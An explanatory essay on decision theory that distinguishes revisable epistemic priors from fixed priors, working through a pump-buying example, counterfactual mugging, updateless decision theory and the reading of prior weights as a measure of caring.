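# The two senses of "prior" in decision theory, and how to separate prior from utility when modelling another agent

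## What are the two senses of "prior"?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty. Its standard model describes an agent by a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, usually called the agent's prior, and a utility function, which measures how much the agent wants each outcome. "Prior" has two meanings. Most statisticians and philosophers use it for an opinion that an agent holds before seeing some evidence and revises afterwards. Some decision theorists use it for a set of weights on possible worlds that is part of the agent's preferences and that the agent does not revise in response to evidence. The two senses are easy to confuse because they lead to the same choices in everyday problems.

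### Worlds, utility and expected utility

A possible world (economists call it a "state") is one complete way things might be, at the level of detail used in the decision problem. An event is a set of possible worlds.

A buyer is considering a second-hand pump that is either sound or worn, and the seller offers two test runs. A sound pump passes each run with probability 3/4 and a worn pump with probability 1/4. Given the pump's condition, the two results are independent. A world specifies the pump's condition and both results, so there are eight worlds. "The pump passes the first run" is an event containing four of them.

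A probability distribution gives every world a number from 0 to 1, with all the numbers adding up to 1. The probability of an event is the sum over its worlds. If the buyer starts out thinking that sound and worn are equally likely, the eight numbers are these:

| Results of the two runs | Pump sound | Pump worn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass, pass | 9/32 | 1/32 | 10/32 |
| pass, fail | 3/32 | 3/32 | 6/32 |
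| fail, pass | 3/32 | 3/32 | 6/32 |
| fail, fail | 1/32 | 9/32 | 10/32 |

The first entry, for example, is 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4.

Until the early 20th century, most writers used "utility" to mean a psychological quantity such as pleasure. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* use it for everything that motivates an agent, including duty, habit and concern for others. Whether an agent's choices fit a utility function can then depend on what counts as part of an outcome. In an example from the notes, Emily is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one, and later refuses £1 to swap. No utility function fits her choices if her utility depends only on which mug and how much money she has, but one does if an outcome can include giving up something she already owns.

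Suppose that owning a sound pump has utility 8 for the buyer, owning a worn one −12, and going home without a pump 0. The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over worlds, of the weight of the world times the utility of what happens there:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w*) × *u*(*a*, *w*)

Before any test, buying has expected utility 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × (−12) = −2. Not buying has expected utility 0, so the buyer should not buy.

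Even in this simple setting, utility can depend on belief. According to the lecture notes, people want many things only because of what they believe. For example, someone wants a hammer because she thinks it will help her hang a picture. Similarly, "buying the pump" is worth −2 to a buyer who thinks the pump is equally likely to be worn or sound, but it would be worth 3 to a buyer with the same tastes who was 75% confident that it was sound. To separate belief from utility, one has to assign utilities to outcomes described so fully that no relevant uncertainty remains.

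### The prior as an opinion to be revised

Bayes' rule tells the buyer what to do with a test result. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. Updating means replacing the old distribution by the one conditional on what the agent has observed. Rescorla (2016) quotes an early statement of this by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, for whom the degree of belief in *q* after observing *p* should equal the earlier degree of belief in *q* given *p*. A modern version, which Rescorla takes from John Earman, adds that E must be the strongest proposition the agent has learned for sure. The buyer may not condition on a convenient part of what she saw.

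The pump passes its first run. The overall chance of that was 1/2, so the probability that the pump is sound becomes (3/4 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 3/4. Buying now has expected utility 3. Then the pump passes again. This time the buyer starts from 3/4, and the rule gives

(3/4 × 3/4) / (3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4) = 9/10

and an expected utility of 6.

The figure of 3/4 was the posterior (the revised probability) after the first run and the prior for the second. An epistemic prior, in this sense, is the set of probabilities an agent holds before seeing some evidence and revises using that evidence. Whether a probability is a prior depends on its role in a calculation, so one person's prior may well be another's posterior. For example, a doctor who reads a test result takes the test's error rate as given, while the researchers who measured that rate arrived at it by updating on trials.

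### The prior that stays put

The same learning can also be described without changing the original distribution. In a 2009 online exchange about how to define preference, one participant said that the prior over the whole space never changes once it is fixed, and that observing and updating are only a matter of choosing which events to work with.

For the pump, this means that the buyer never rewrites the table. When the pump passes its first run, she looks only at the top two rows, which have a total weight of 16/32. The sound worlds in those rows have 12/32, which is 3/4 of that total. After the second pass, she looks only at the top row, where the sound world has 9/10 of the weight. These figures necessarily match the earlier ones, because P(H | E) is defined as the weight of H and E together divided by the weight of E.

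The other participant in the exchange objected that real learning happens when people change their estimates of how likely outcomes are, not when they reclassify the outcomes. The reply was that this confuses the probability space and its measure (here the eight-cell table) with the distribution of a particular quantity defined on that space (here the pump's condition). The distribution moves from 1/2 to 3/4 to 9/10, while the space and its measure stay the same.

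A prior in this larger sense includes both a starting opinion and how that opinion changes with evidence. A summary of the 2007 essay *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, which Tyrrell_McAllister reposted in 2011 from the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes a Bayesian prior as a probability for every possible sequence of observations, in effect a giant look-up table. The right-hand column above is a small one. It gives a probability of 1/2 that the second run is a pass, which rises to 10/16 once the first run is a pass. Another buyer with a different prior might give each of the four sequences a probability of 1/4. She would also start at 1/2, but she would stay there whatever the first run showed, because the two runs are independent under her prior.

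It is easy to find such a table for a single change of opinion. If a buyer goes from 1/2 to 3/4 for no visible reason, an observer can suppose that she updated on an unseen signal that is three times as likely from a sound pump as from a worn one. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) extends an older result of this kind to a whole set of possible posteriors. It shows that a single conditioning model fits them if and only if a general form of the reflection principle connects them to the prior. In its simplest form, the principle requires today's probability to be an average of the probabilities the agent might hold tomorrow. The first buyer meets this requirement because she will hold 3/4 after a pass and 1/4 after a fail, each with probability 1/2, and the average is 1/2. A buyer who starts at 1/2 and would move to 3/4 after a pass but stay at 1/2 after a fail does not meet it, because her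 average is above 1/2 if a pass has any chance of happening, and no table that gives it a chance can reproduce her opinions.

Philosophers use a related notion, the ur-prior, for the probabilities an agent has, or ought to have, before any evidence. On a common version, an agent's opinion at any moment should be the ur-prior conditional on all the evidence she has then. This can differ from updating step by step. If the buyer forgets the first test, Bayes' rule can't remove that test's effect from her current 9/10, but conditioning the ur-prior on the one pass she remembers gives 3/4. In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham lists loss of evidence among several problems with ordinary updating that motivate such a rule. Meacham also warns that different authors have understood the rule differently, and that their versions solve different problems.

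An ur-prior never changes, but that alone does not make it "fixed" in the stronger sense that matters for decision theory, because the agent still uses it to form opinions and acts on those opinions. A fixed prior is a set of weights on possible worlds that an agent uses to rank its policies, and no observation changes those weights. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation.

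Suppose the buyer has to decide after one run. She has four policies, and the original weights rank them as follows:

- buy only after a pass: 3/8 × 8 + 1/8 × (−12) = 1.5
- never buy: 0
- always buy: −2
- buy only after a fail: 1/8 × 8 + 3/8 × (−12) = −3.5

The best policy is to buy after a pass and go home after a fail. A buyer who waits for the result and then updates does the same, since buying has expected utility 3 after a pass and −7 after a fail.

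The agreement follows from how a policy is scored. The score is a sum with one part for each observation, and each part is the probability of the observation times the expected utility, given that observation, of what the policy does next. As long as the act chosen after one observation has no effect on what happens in worlds with a different observation, the agent can maximize each part separately, which is what an updating agent does. This condition holds for pumps and for most ordinary purchases. It fails, for instance, when somebody predicts what the agent would do after a fail and sets the price after a pass accordingly. In such cases, an updateless agent, which picks its policy by a fixed prior and sticks to it, can choose differently from an updating one.

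### Where the two senses come apart

The two senses differ most plainly in what happens to the weights after an observation. Once the pump has passed, a buyer with an epistemic prior stops counting the worlds in which it failed, while a buyer with a fixed prior still gives those worlds half of the total weight when she evaluates her policy. A buyer can also revise an epistemic prior for other reasons. She may find a mistake in her arithmetic, or realise that the pump could be counterfeit, a possibility missing from her table.

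People who use "prior" in the same sense still disagree about whether a prior can be mistaken. *Testing for Priors* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) sets out the dispute over epistemic priors. Objective Bayesians, such as the physicist E. T. Jaynes, hold that there are norms for choosing a prior beyond the laws of probability, while subjective Bayesians require only that it obey those laws. Even a subjective Bayesian can choose a prior that misrepresents their own beliefs, because, as Lopez-Wild argues, people working on common statistical problems are often unsure which prior best represents what they believe.

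If an agent's prior is fixed, the only error it can make about that prior may be to misjudge what it is. One defender of this view compared the prior to the mass of the electron: an agent can misjudge its prior without the prior being wrong, just as a physicist can misestimate the mass without the mass being wrong. The obvious objection is that an agent whose prior is closer to the truth will learn faster, which looks like a way of being more correct.

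The contrast is less sharp for the most basic epistemic priors, which rest on no earlier evidence. In the discussion under the philosophy blog post *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, one contributor accepts that calling someone else's basic prior irrational means judging it by one's own. The contributor compares this to the view in ethics that calling an act wrong expresses the speaker's values, but calls their own position peculiar and would like a better one.

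The third difference is whether the prior is part of the agent's preferences. A buyer who thinks the pump is as likely to be worn as sound doesn't want it to be worn, and her probability of 1/2 is not part of her preferences. A fixed prior, however, is part of the agent's preferences, along with the utility function. On one reading, the caring measure, a world's weight is how much the agent cares about what happens there.

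### Prior information is something else

Both kinds of prior are easy to confuse with prior information, the background assumptions that an agent brings to a problem. Careful writers show these assumptions in the notation by writing P(H | E, X), where X is everything taken for granted apart from the evidence E. The prior probability of H is then P(H | X). The buyer's X includes the assumptions that a pump has only two conditions and that a sound pump passes three runs in four.

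X is a body of information, not a distribution. Lopez-Wild quotes Jaynes's rule that two problems with the same prior information should receive the same prior probabilities. The rule would be trivial if the information and the probabilities were the same thing. Like a fixed prior, X can't be shifted by any test result, but the reason is different. X is true in all eight worlds, so it has probability 1 before and after any result. If the buyer begins to suspect that the seller has rigged the tests, she needs a larger table that includes worlds where the tests are rigged.

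### Describing another agent

So far the buyer's probabilities and utilities were given, but an observer has to infer them from her preferences. A prior-utility pair is a prior and a utility function that together represent an agent's preferences, meaning that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility under the pair. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, prove that such pairs exist for an agent who ranks events, if the ranking satisfies certain axioms. The pair represents the ranking through conditional expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average utility of the worlds in an event.

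The 2009 exchange began with the first participant's proposal to start with a preference over events and then choose any prior and utility function that reproduce it. The second thought this was backwards, and that someone choosing between blackjack and the lottery should get the utilities from the prizes and the probabilities from each game's record, and only then work out which to play. The objection is good if "prior" means an epistemic prior, because a game's record is evidence about the chances of winning, not about what the player likes. It is much weaker if "prior" means one half of a description of the player's preferences.

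An observer of the pump sale faces the same choice of meaning. He sees the buyer walk away from an untested pump and buy one that has passed a run. A prior of 1/2 with utilities of 8, −12 and 0 fits everything she did equally well whether 1/2 was an opinion that she gave up when the pump passed or is a weight by which she still judges her policy. Anyone who describes another agent by a prior and a utility function therefore needs to specify which sense of "prior" they mean.

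## Why would an agent act on a prior it never updates?

The pump buyer made the same choices with a fixed prior as she would have made by updating, even though the fixed prior took no account of what she had seen. A short proof shows when the two methods lead to the same choices.

### Why the two kinds of agent usually agree

As with the pump, a policy π can be scored one observation at a time:

EU(π) = Σ P(*o*) × EU(π(*o*) | *o*)

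where the sum runs over the observations *o*, π(*o*) is the act that the policy prescribes after *o*, and EU(π(*o*) | *o*) is the expected utility of that act by the probabilities conditional on *o*.

The formula assumes that what happens after one observation doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after another. Each act then appears in exactly one term, so the best policy makes every term as large as possible. Since the agent's choice doesn't affect P(*o*), the largest term comes from the act with the highest expected utility conditional on *o*, which is the act an updating agent chooses. (If P(*o*) is zero, the observation adds nothing to the total, and Bayes' rule has no answer either.)

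In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai describes an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a higher score the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The program gives equal weight to every possible order of draws and never changes these weights. With a logarithmic score, the best policy by those weights is to state the proportion of red balls among those left in the urn. In one sample run, the program states 0.5, then 0.44 after a red ball, 0.375 after another red, and 0.43 after a white.

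The program never sets the weight of any order to zero, even though it would look to an observer as if it were updating. A prediction made after two red balls affects the score only in orders that begin with two red balls. All other orders contribute the same amount whatever the prediction is, so the program can ignore them when comparing predictions.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard counterexample to the assumption is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, an honest being who predicts people's choices very reliably, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this after the toss, when Omega says the coin came up tails and asks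 for the money.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the prior, paying is a much better policy than refusing. But an agent that updates on seeing tails assigns heads a probability of zero. It then values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, so it refuses.

The proof doesn't apply here because the act on tails also determines what happens on heads. The act therefore appears in two terms of the sum, and an agent that looks only at the tails term misses the larger effect on heads.

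The coin does not have to be fair. If *w* is the fixed weight on heads and utility is simply money, paying is the better policy when

10,000*w* − 100(1 − *w*) > 0

which means that *w* must be above 100/10,100, or about 1%. Omega doesn't have to be infallible either. With a fair coin, it is enough that Omega is more than one percentage point likelier to reward an agent that would pay than one that would refuse.

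### Updateless decision theory

The two best-known decision theories are causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what the agent should expect on learning that it has performed it. In *Updateless Decision Theory*, abramdemski and JoshuaFox explain that agents following either theory refuse to pay Omega when asked, but would commit to paying if they could do so early enough, which for the causal agent means before Omega makes its prediction. This is dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent able to commit in advance would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes in the moment.

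Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first described in the 2009 post, avoids the inconsistency by having the agent follow the policy that is best under its fixed prior. Such an agent pays Omega even if it never committed to paying beforehand.

In Wei Dai's first version, the agent waited for an observation and then chose the single act that was best by its prior. This can go wrong when the agent needs to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it either $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that picks one act at a time may take the $10, if its prior leads it to expect that it would take $10 in the other case. An agent that compares whole policies always takes $20. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out the corrected procedure,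 in which the agent calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one, all of which it can do before it observes anything. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the output.

The 2009 post also states when an updateless agent has a separate prior. In the post, worlds are computer programs, and the agent has preferences about how they run. If what it wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, its preferences split into a weight for each program and a utility function for each program's run. Otherwise, the agent needs a single utility function over all the runs together. For example, an agent that wanted to be equally rich on heads and on tails would not fit the ordinary formula, and an observer could not infer a prior from its choices in the usual way.

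### What an observer would get wrong

Suppose an observer sees an agent pay Omega on tails. If he knows that the agent is updateless and values only money, he can conclude that it gives heads a weight of more than 1%, even though it knows that heads didn't happen. If he assumes instead that the agent updates, its probability for heads must be zero when it pays, so he needs another explanation. He might attribute to the agent an odd utility function, on which giving Omega $100 is better than keeping it, or a false belief, such as that there is a 2% chance Omega will hand over the $10,000 anyway.

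Either explanation leads to bad predictions. Someone who likes giving money to Omega would pay even if there were no prize on heads, and someone with the false belief would stop after seeing proof that no reward was coming. The updateless agent accepts that no reward is coming and pays anyway, but it stops if the prize on heads is too small. The threshold is $100 with equal weights and $300 with a weight of 1/4 on heads. The observer could therefore estimate the weight by varying the prize, if he already knew how the agent's utility depends on money.

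The same mistake is possible in more ordinary settings. abramdemski and JoshuaFox describe Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals a small amount. Retaliating now would only add to Alice's losses, so if she does it, an observer might conclude that she enjoys revenge. But suppose she loses 10 from the theft and another 50 from retaliating, and that Bob always steals from people who let it go but only 5% of the time from people who retaliate. Alice then loses 10 on average if her policy is to let thefts go, and 0.05 × 60 = 3 if her policy is to retaliate. An updateless Alice therefore retaliates even if she has no taste for revenge.

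Paying Omega doesn't prove that an agent is updateless, though. An agent that updates may suspect that it is a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction, in which case the real coin has landed heads and paying will earn the original agent $10,000. If the simulated agent cares about the original's money, it pays when it thinks the probability that it is a simulation is above 100/10,100. That is the same threshold as before, so we can't tell from the payment alone whether the 1% is a fixed weight on a world the agent knows to be unreal or an ordinary belief about whether it is in a simulation.

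An agent that refuses to pay Omega may also be updateless. In one variation, a second predictor called No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the prior assigns probability *p* to No-mega and 1 − *p* to the original problem. A payer expects (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a refuser expects *p* × $10,000, so an updateless agent refuses Omega if *p* is more than about a third.

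### Why lose money in the only branch that is real?

The most natural objection to paying is that the agent loses a real $100, while the $10,000 goes to a possible version of itself that it will never meet. The wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* reports a distinction that makes this objection more precise. In "all-upside" cases, an updateless agent does better in the situation it is in. In "mixed-upside" cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the benefits go to other possible selves. A defender of UDT therefore can't justify paying Omega by pointing to all-upside cases.

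Many philosophers would add that an act can be irrational even if it is good to be the kind of agent who would do it. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a theory closely related to UDT, makes this point with a problem in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box only if it expects the person to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the first, so on this view it is the rational choice, even though almost everyone who takes only the first ends up with a million. Likewise, someone could be glad to be disposed to pay Omega and still think that paying is a mistake.

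The usual reply is that the agent is choosing for both branches. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, the two have equal weight, and neither fact changes when the agent learns it is in the tails universe. This describes the updateless view clearly, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that learning this should change the weights.

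The decision theorist Abram Demski has recently argued against reconciling UDT with older theories by saying that UDT identifies the best policy while they identify the best act. One of his arguments concerns how to test a decision procedure. He treats a decision problem as a process that consults the procedure, perhaps several times and perhaps about hypothetical observations, and then produces a world. The test is fair only if the probabilities given to the procedure are calibrated, meaning that they match the chances the process generates.

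Demski considers two versions of this requirement. In the first, the probabilities only have to match the true chances given the observation, and Omega may ask what the agent would do on seeing tails even when the coin has landed heads. Agents that pay then do better on average. In the second, Omega may not fool the agent even in a hypothetical, so an agent that seems to see tails must consider that it may exist only in Omega's prediction. An updating agent then has the information it needs to pay. Demski prefers the first version because it seems to cover more problems, but he could imagine the two being equally general. The argument assumes that agents should be judged by their average performance, which someone who cares only about the branch they are in will reject.

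Demski's other argument is about what an agent is. He thinks a single agent's decisions should serve common purposes, as an animal's heart and teeth do. An updating agent's decisions don't, because it would spend money before the toss to force itself to pay Omega, and spend money after the toss to get out of paying. But Demski allows that a coherent agent could refuse to pay. An agent that is unsure what it ought to care about may treat how the coin landed as part of that uncertainty, because it wants good outcomes in the real world and not in some other one. So whether a coherent agent pays also depends on whether it cares about the other branch, which is what the prior's weights express if the prior is a caring measure.

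### How much should the fixed prior know?

In counterfactual mugging, the problem specifies the weight of 1/2. Real agents have held many probabilities over their lives, and it isn't obvious which to fix as the prior. An example in one early discussion uses an urn containing a single marble instead of a coin. Omega gives the agent 1,000 units of utility if the marble is red, provided the agent would have given up 1,000 units if it were blue. Because the stakes are equal, an updateless agent gives up the units only if its prior weight on red is above 1/2. Suppose the agent's probability of red started at 0.5, rose to 0.7 after it studied the urn, and fell to 0.4 after it saw a prediction market. It is indifferent if its prior is 0.5, gives up the units if it is 0.7, and refuses if it is 0.4.

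One participant in that discussion answered that the agent should use its original prior and treat everything it has learned since as information about which branch it is in. The participant admitted that this works less well if the agent has to infer its prior from evidence in the real branch.

A prior can include too much information or too little. If the prior already includes the fact that the coin landed tails, the agent has no reason to pay, and it loses a deal it would have welcomed just before the toss. If the prior includes too little, the agent makes sacrifices for worlds it doesn't take seriously. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a dialogue between Demski and an imaginary critic, the critic proposes using exactly our own prior, neither broader nor better informed. Demski replies that we don't know precisely what our own prior is. People who are still working out which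 prior they endorse have a reason to let some of what they learn change it.

The problem also arises with mathematical facts, since Omega could replace the coin with a digit of pi that the agent hasn't calculated. Knowing the digit may be useful elsewhere, but an agent that has built it into its prior can no longer gain from the deal. Many theories fall between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and they differ in which information goes into the prior.

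Causal and evidential decision theory avoid this difficulty because their advice depends only on the agent's current probabilities and utilities (and, for the causal theory, on information about causes). UDT also needs a prior, which makes an observer's task harder because they have to find out which facts the agent has built into it. Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists several problems with the theory, including how humans should reason about correlations between their own decisions and other agents', and describes most of them as "wide open".

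### What if the prior is poor?

An updating agent with a bad prior can often recover as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent can recover only if its prior favours a policy that responds to the evidence. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* illustrates the danger with Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having the policy that an updating agent would follow. Suppose an agent's prior gives a weight of 1/2 to Lizard World and 1/2 to an Earth where Omega tosses its coin. A policy of paying Omega adds 1/2 × 4,950 = 2,475 to the agent's expected utility, and a policy of refusing adds half of the lizards' reward. If that reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent refuses Omega, no matter how sure it becomes that it lives on Earth and that the lizards don't exist.

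Defenders of UDT have several answers. One is that updateless agents do learn, in the sense that their policies can respond to any information, and that they ignore information only when the prior favours ignoring it. This is correct, but everything then depends on the prior, which Lizard World gives us reason to question. A second answer is that updating agents can have the same trouble. Someone might start out convinced that a god who never intervenes in this life will reward people after death for not eating apples, and never eat one. The comparison is fair, although an updating agent at least disregards worlds that its observations have ruled out.

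Defenders can also point out that a prior broad enough to include Lizard World will include worlds with the opposite incentives, and that these may cancel out. Demski has conceded that he overstated how often an updateless agent would fail to learn, but he doubts that everything cancels. The problem also depends on how much weight the prior gives Lizard World. If the weight is one in a million, the lizards must offer about $5 billion to change the agent's decision. A carefully chosen prior and a limit on how good any outcome can be would therefore remove much of the problem. But agents need broad priors to learn about unfamiliar worlds, and a broad prior can include many worlds like Lizard World.

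The essay's other main example is an iterated mugging. Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The calculation is the same each time, so an updateless agent pays forever, even though it knows the coin landed tails. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000.

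As an argument, this is weaker than it looks. Anyone willing to pay once should also be willing to accept a single deal with weekly instalments, and the iterated version is hardly different. Demski later acknowledged that the example mostly appeals to people who already share his intuition. It does become more interesting if the agent's willingness to pay can depend on how much one branch has already given up. He suggests treating the branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will ask five times, and the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches:

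| Times the agent pays | Wealth on tails | Wealth on heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice, whereas an agent maximizing expected money would pay all five times. This result assumes that both branches get nothing if they fail to agree. If the tails branch could keep its $500 without an agreement, it would have no reason to agree to any payment. Demski recognizes this when he says that the paying branch gets nothing from a single mugging.

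### Letting the prior change

Demski also proposes a principle called Eventual Learning. At any time, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time moves forward without limit. For example, an agent that always used its beliefs from a year ago would pay Omega in the iterated mugging for the first year and then stop, and it would eventually forget about Lizard World. Demski argues that one can't say UDT solves a decision problem without explaining how the agent learned that it was facing the problem, though he doesn't insist on Eventual Learning as a rule of rationality.

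The imaginary critic objects that this agent is dynamically inconsistent, because at the start it would want to bind itself to keep paying. The critic adds that an updateless agent departs from the locally best act only when its prior gives it a good reason, and that Eventual Learning requires it to ignore that reason. Demski answers that a reason supplied by the prior is good only if the prior is good. He also notes that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave its own decision procedure unchanged, and he suspects that one with a broad prior would change it. An alternative is to keep UDT and look for a prior under which the agent ends up learning anyway, but whether a suitably rich one exists is an open problem.

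A more limited change is to revise the prior only when the agent thinks of a possibility it had left out. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, calls an agent closed-minded if it sticks to its plan in such cases. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it then switches to the one that is best by that prior. This differs from Bayesian updating because the agent still considers the worlds that its observations have ruled out.

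Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. The other driver predicts Alice's policy perfectly and keeps going only if she would swerve in response. Alice therefore plans never to swerve, and she expects him to give way. When he keeps going, she considers for the first time that some drivers might be crazy and keep going whatever she does. Her utility is −1 if she swerves, −10 if they crash and 0 if the other driver gives way. If her revised prior gives crazy drivers a weight of *p*, never swerving has an expected utility of −10*p*, because normal drivers give way to her. Swerving whenever the other driver keeps going has an expected utility of −1, so she should swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

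If *p* is 5%, Alice's best policy is still never to swerve. Given that policy, a normal driver would have given way, so she knows that the driver in front of her must be crazy. She would swerve if she updated on this, but because she remains updateless, she crashes into him, which is an uncomfortable consequence of her policy.

If *p* is above 1/10, a normal driver can exploit Alice. He can foresee that if he keeps going, she will think of crazy drivers and swerve, so he keeps going on purpose. She loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that in general an agent can't both be immune to such exploitation and always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They favour following that policy, because an agent that ignores important possibilities can do far worse than one that others sometimes exploit.

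Philosophers disagree about how an agent should revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility. A popular proposal is to keep the relative weights of the possibilities it already had in mind, but this doesn't determine how much weight the new one should get. Some philosophers also reject the proposal because thinking of a new possibility can be a reason to change the relative weights of the old ones.

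An observer can easily mistake an open-minded agent for an updating one, because both may swerve when the other driver unexpectedly keeps going. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see them in a case like counterfactual mugging, where the open-minded agent may still pay for the sake of a branch it knows isn't real.

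## Can a fixed prior be wrong, or does it say how much the agent cares?

An updateless agent that pays Omega when the coin lands tails still gives heads half of the weight, even though it knows the result. That weight can't be its opinion about how the coin landed, so whether the weight can be mistaken depends on what else it represents.

### Four readings of the weights

Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists four things that the weights on possible worlds might mean. The readings also differ about which worlds are real. Here they are for a pump buyer who gives a total weight of 1/2 to the worlds where the pump is sound:

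| Reading | What is real | What the weight of 1/2 means |
|---|---|---|
| Which world is real | One possible world | She is 50% confident that the real world has a sound pump |
| Which world the agent is in | All possible worlds | She is 50% confident that she is in a world with a sound pump |
| Degree of reality | All possible worlds, to different degrees | Worlds with a sound pump have half of the total reality |
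| Caring | All possible worlds | Worlds with a sound pump get half of her total concern |

Dai finds something arbitrary in every reading of the prior. If only one world is real, there seems to be no reason why it should be this one, and we are very lucky to be alive, since most possible worlds are lifeless. We also know nothing about the process that made one world real, so we have no basis for choosing the prior probabilities. Dai makes the same complaint about the reading in which worlds are real to different degrees.

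If all worlds are real and the agent only wonders which one it is in, it has no reason to favour any of them before it observes anything. But it can't always give them equal weight. Suppose there is one possible world for every whole number. Equal weights would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive, but never to 1. One commenter suggested using calculus, which can spread probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1. Others replied that stretching the scale makes an even spread uneven, so the agent would first have to choose a scale.

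How much an agent cares is arbitrary too, but Dai thinks this may be less of a problem because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. The drawback is that choosing a prior becomes another hard question about values that may never be solved.

Dai illustrates the difficulty with the universal distribution, which treats the history of the world as the output of a universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program) fed with random bits. The probability of getting a given *n*-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ, so worlds that a short program can produce get more weight. But the length of the program depends on the machine. If the shortest program for a world has 10 bits on one machine and 30 on another, the shortest program is about a million times more likely to come up on the first machine. An agent that uses this distribution has already picked a machine, and Dai asks where the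 information in that choice came from if the agent is supposed to be totally ignorant.

Changing the universal machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor, and the usual defence is that enough evidence will outweigh it. But the factor can be enormous, and real agents have limited evidence. One critic pointed out in 2026 that on some universal machine, a very short program produces our laws of physics together with Bigfoot standing in the next room.

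Perhaps we start with some knowledge, because evolution has built useful information into our genes. Dai replies that we can trust our inherited prior only to the extent that evolution works like Bayesian updating. In that case our prior is roughly evolution's posterior, and we still have to explain where evolution's own prior came from.

Dai leans towards the caring reading because it makes arbitrary priors easiest to accept and fits updateless decision theory. The argument from arbitrariness is strongest against people who think a prior must express total ignorance. Subjective Bayesians already allow arbitrary priors without treating them as measures of how much the agent cares. Still, the caring reading does remove one source of discomfort, since an arbitrary preference can't be false in the way an arbitrary belief can.

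### What it means to care about a world

In the discussion under Dai's post, someone asked what a probability of 1/2 for heads means on the caring reading, and was told it means you care equally about the versions of yourself that see heads and the versions that see tails. Another commenter found this bizarre, arguing that if caring about living until tomorrow made us give no weight to worlds where we die, we would happily step in front of a bus.

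The objection rests on confusing caring about an outcome with caring about a world. The utility function measures how good it is to survive, and the weight measures how much it matters what happens in a given world, good or bad. Someone who wants to live and gives weight to worlds where a bus is coming will look before crossing.

A person can also have ordinary beliefs alongside a caring measure. After seeing tails, she can be practically certain that the coin landed tails in her own world and still care about the heads worlds. The agent that pays Omega is in this position.

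But an agent can keep its weights fixed and believe that they measure how real each world is, not how much it cares about each one. It would choose the same policies. One participant in the discussion under *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* expected to care about complex universes in much the same way on either view, but differently if a single universe had been selected at random. The participant attributed this difference to risk aversion. That makes sense, because a gamble that might leave the only real world badly off is different from a policy that certainly helps some real worlds and harms others.

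### Can a prior be incorrect?

In a 2010 online exchange, an objector told the defender who had compared a prior to the mass of the electron that agents with more accurate priors learn faster. The pump example illustrates this. Suppose the pump is sound, and one buyer starts with a probability of 1/2 that it is sound while another starts with 1/100. Each pass triples the odds that the pump is sound, and each fail divides them by three. After one pass, the first buyer thinks the pump is more likely sound than worn. The second starts with odds of 1 to 99 and needs five more passes than fails to think the same.

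The defender replied that an agent with the less accurate prior couldn't recognize the other prior as better. This is true of the two buyers. Suppose each buyer scores a prior by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the pump's actual condition, and uses her own prior to calculate the expected score. The second buyer expects a score of about −0.06 from her prior and −0.69 from the first buyer's. The first buyer expects −0.69 from her prior and about −2.31 from the second buyer's. Each therefore has reason to keep her prior.

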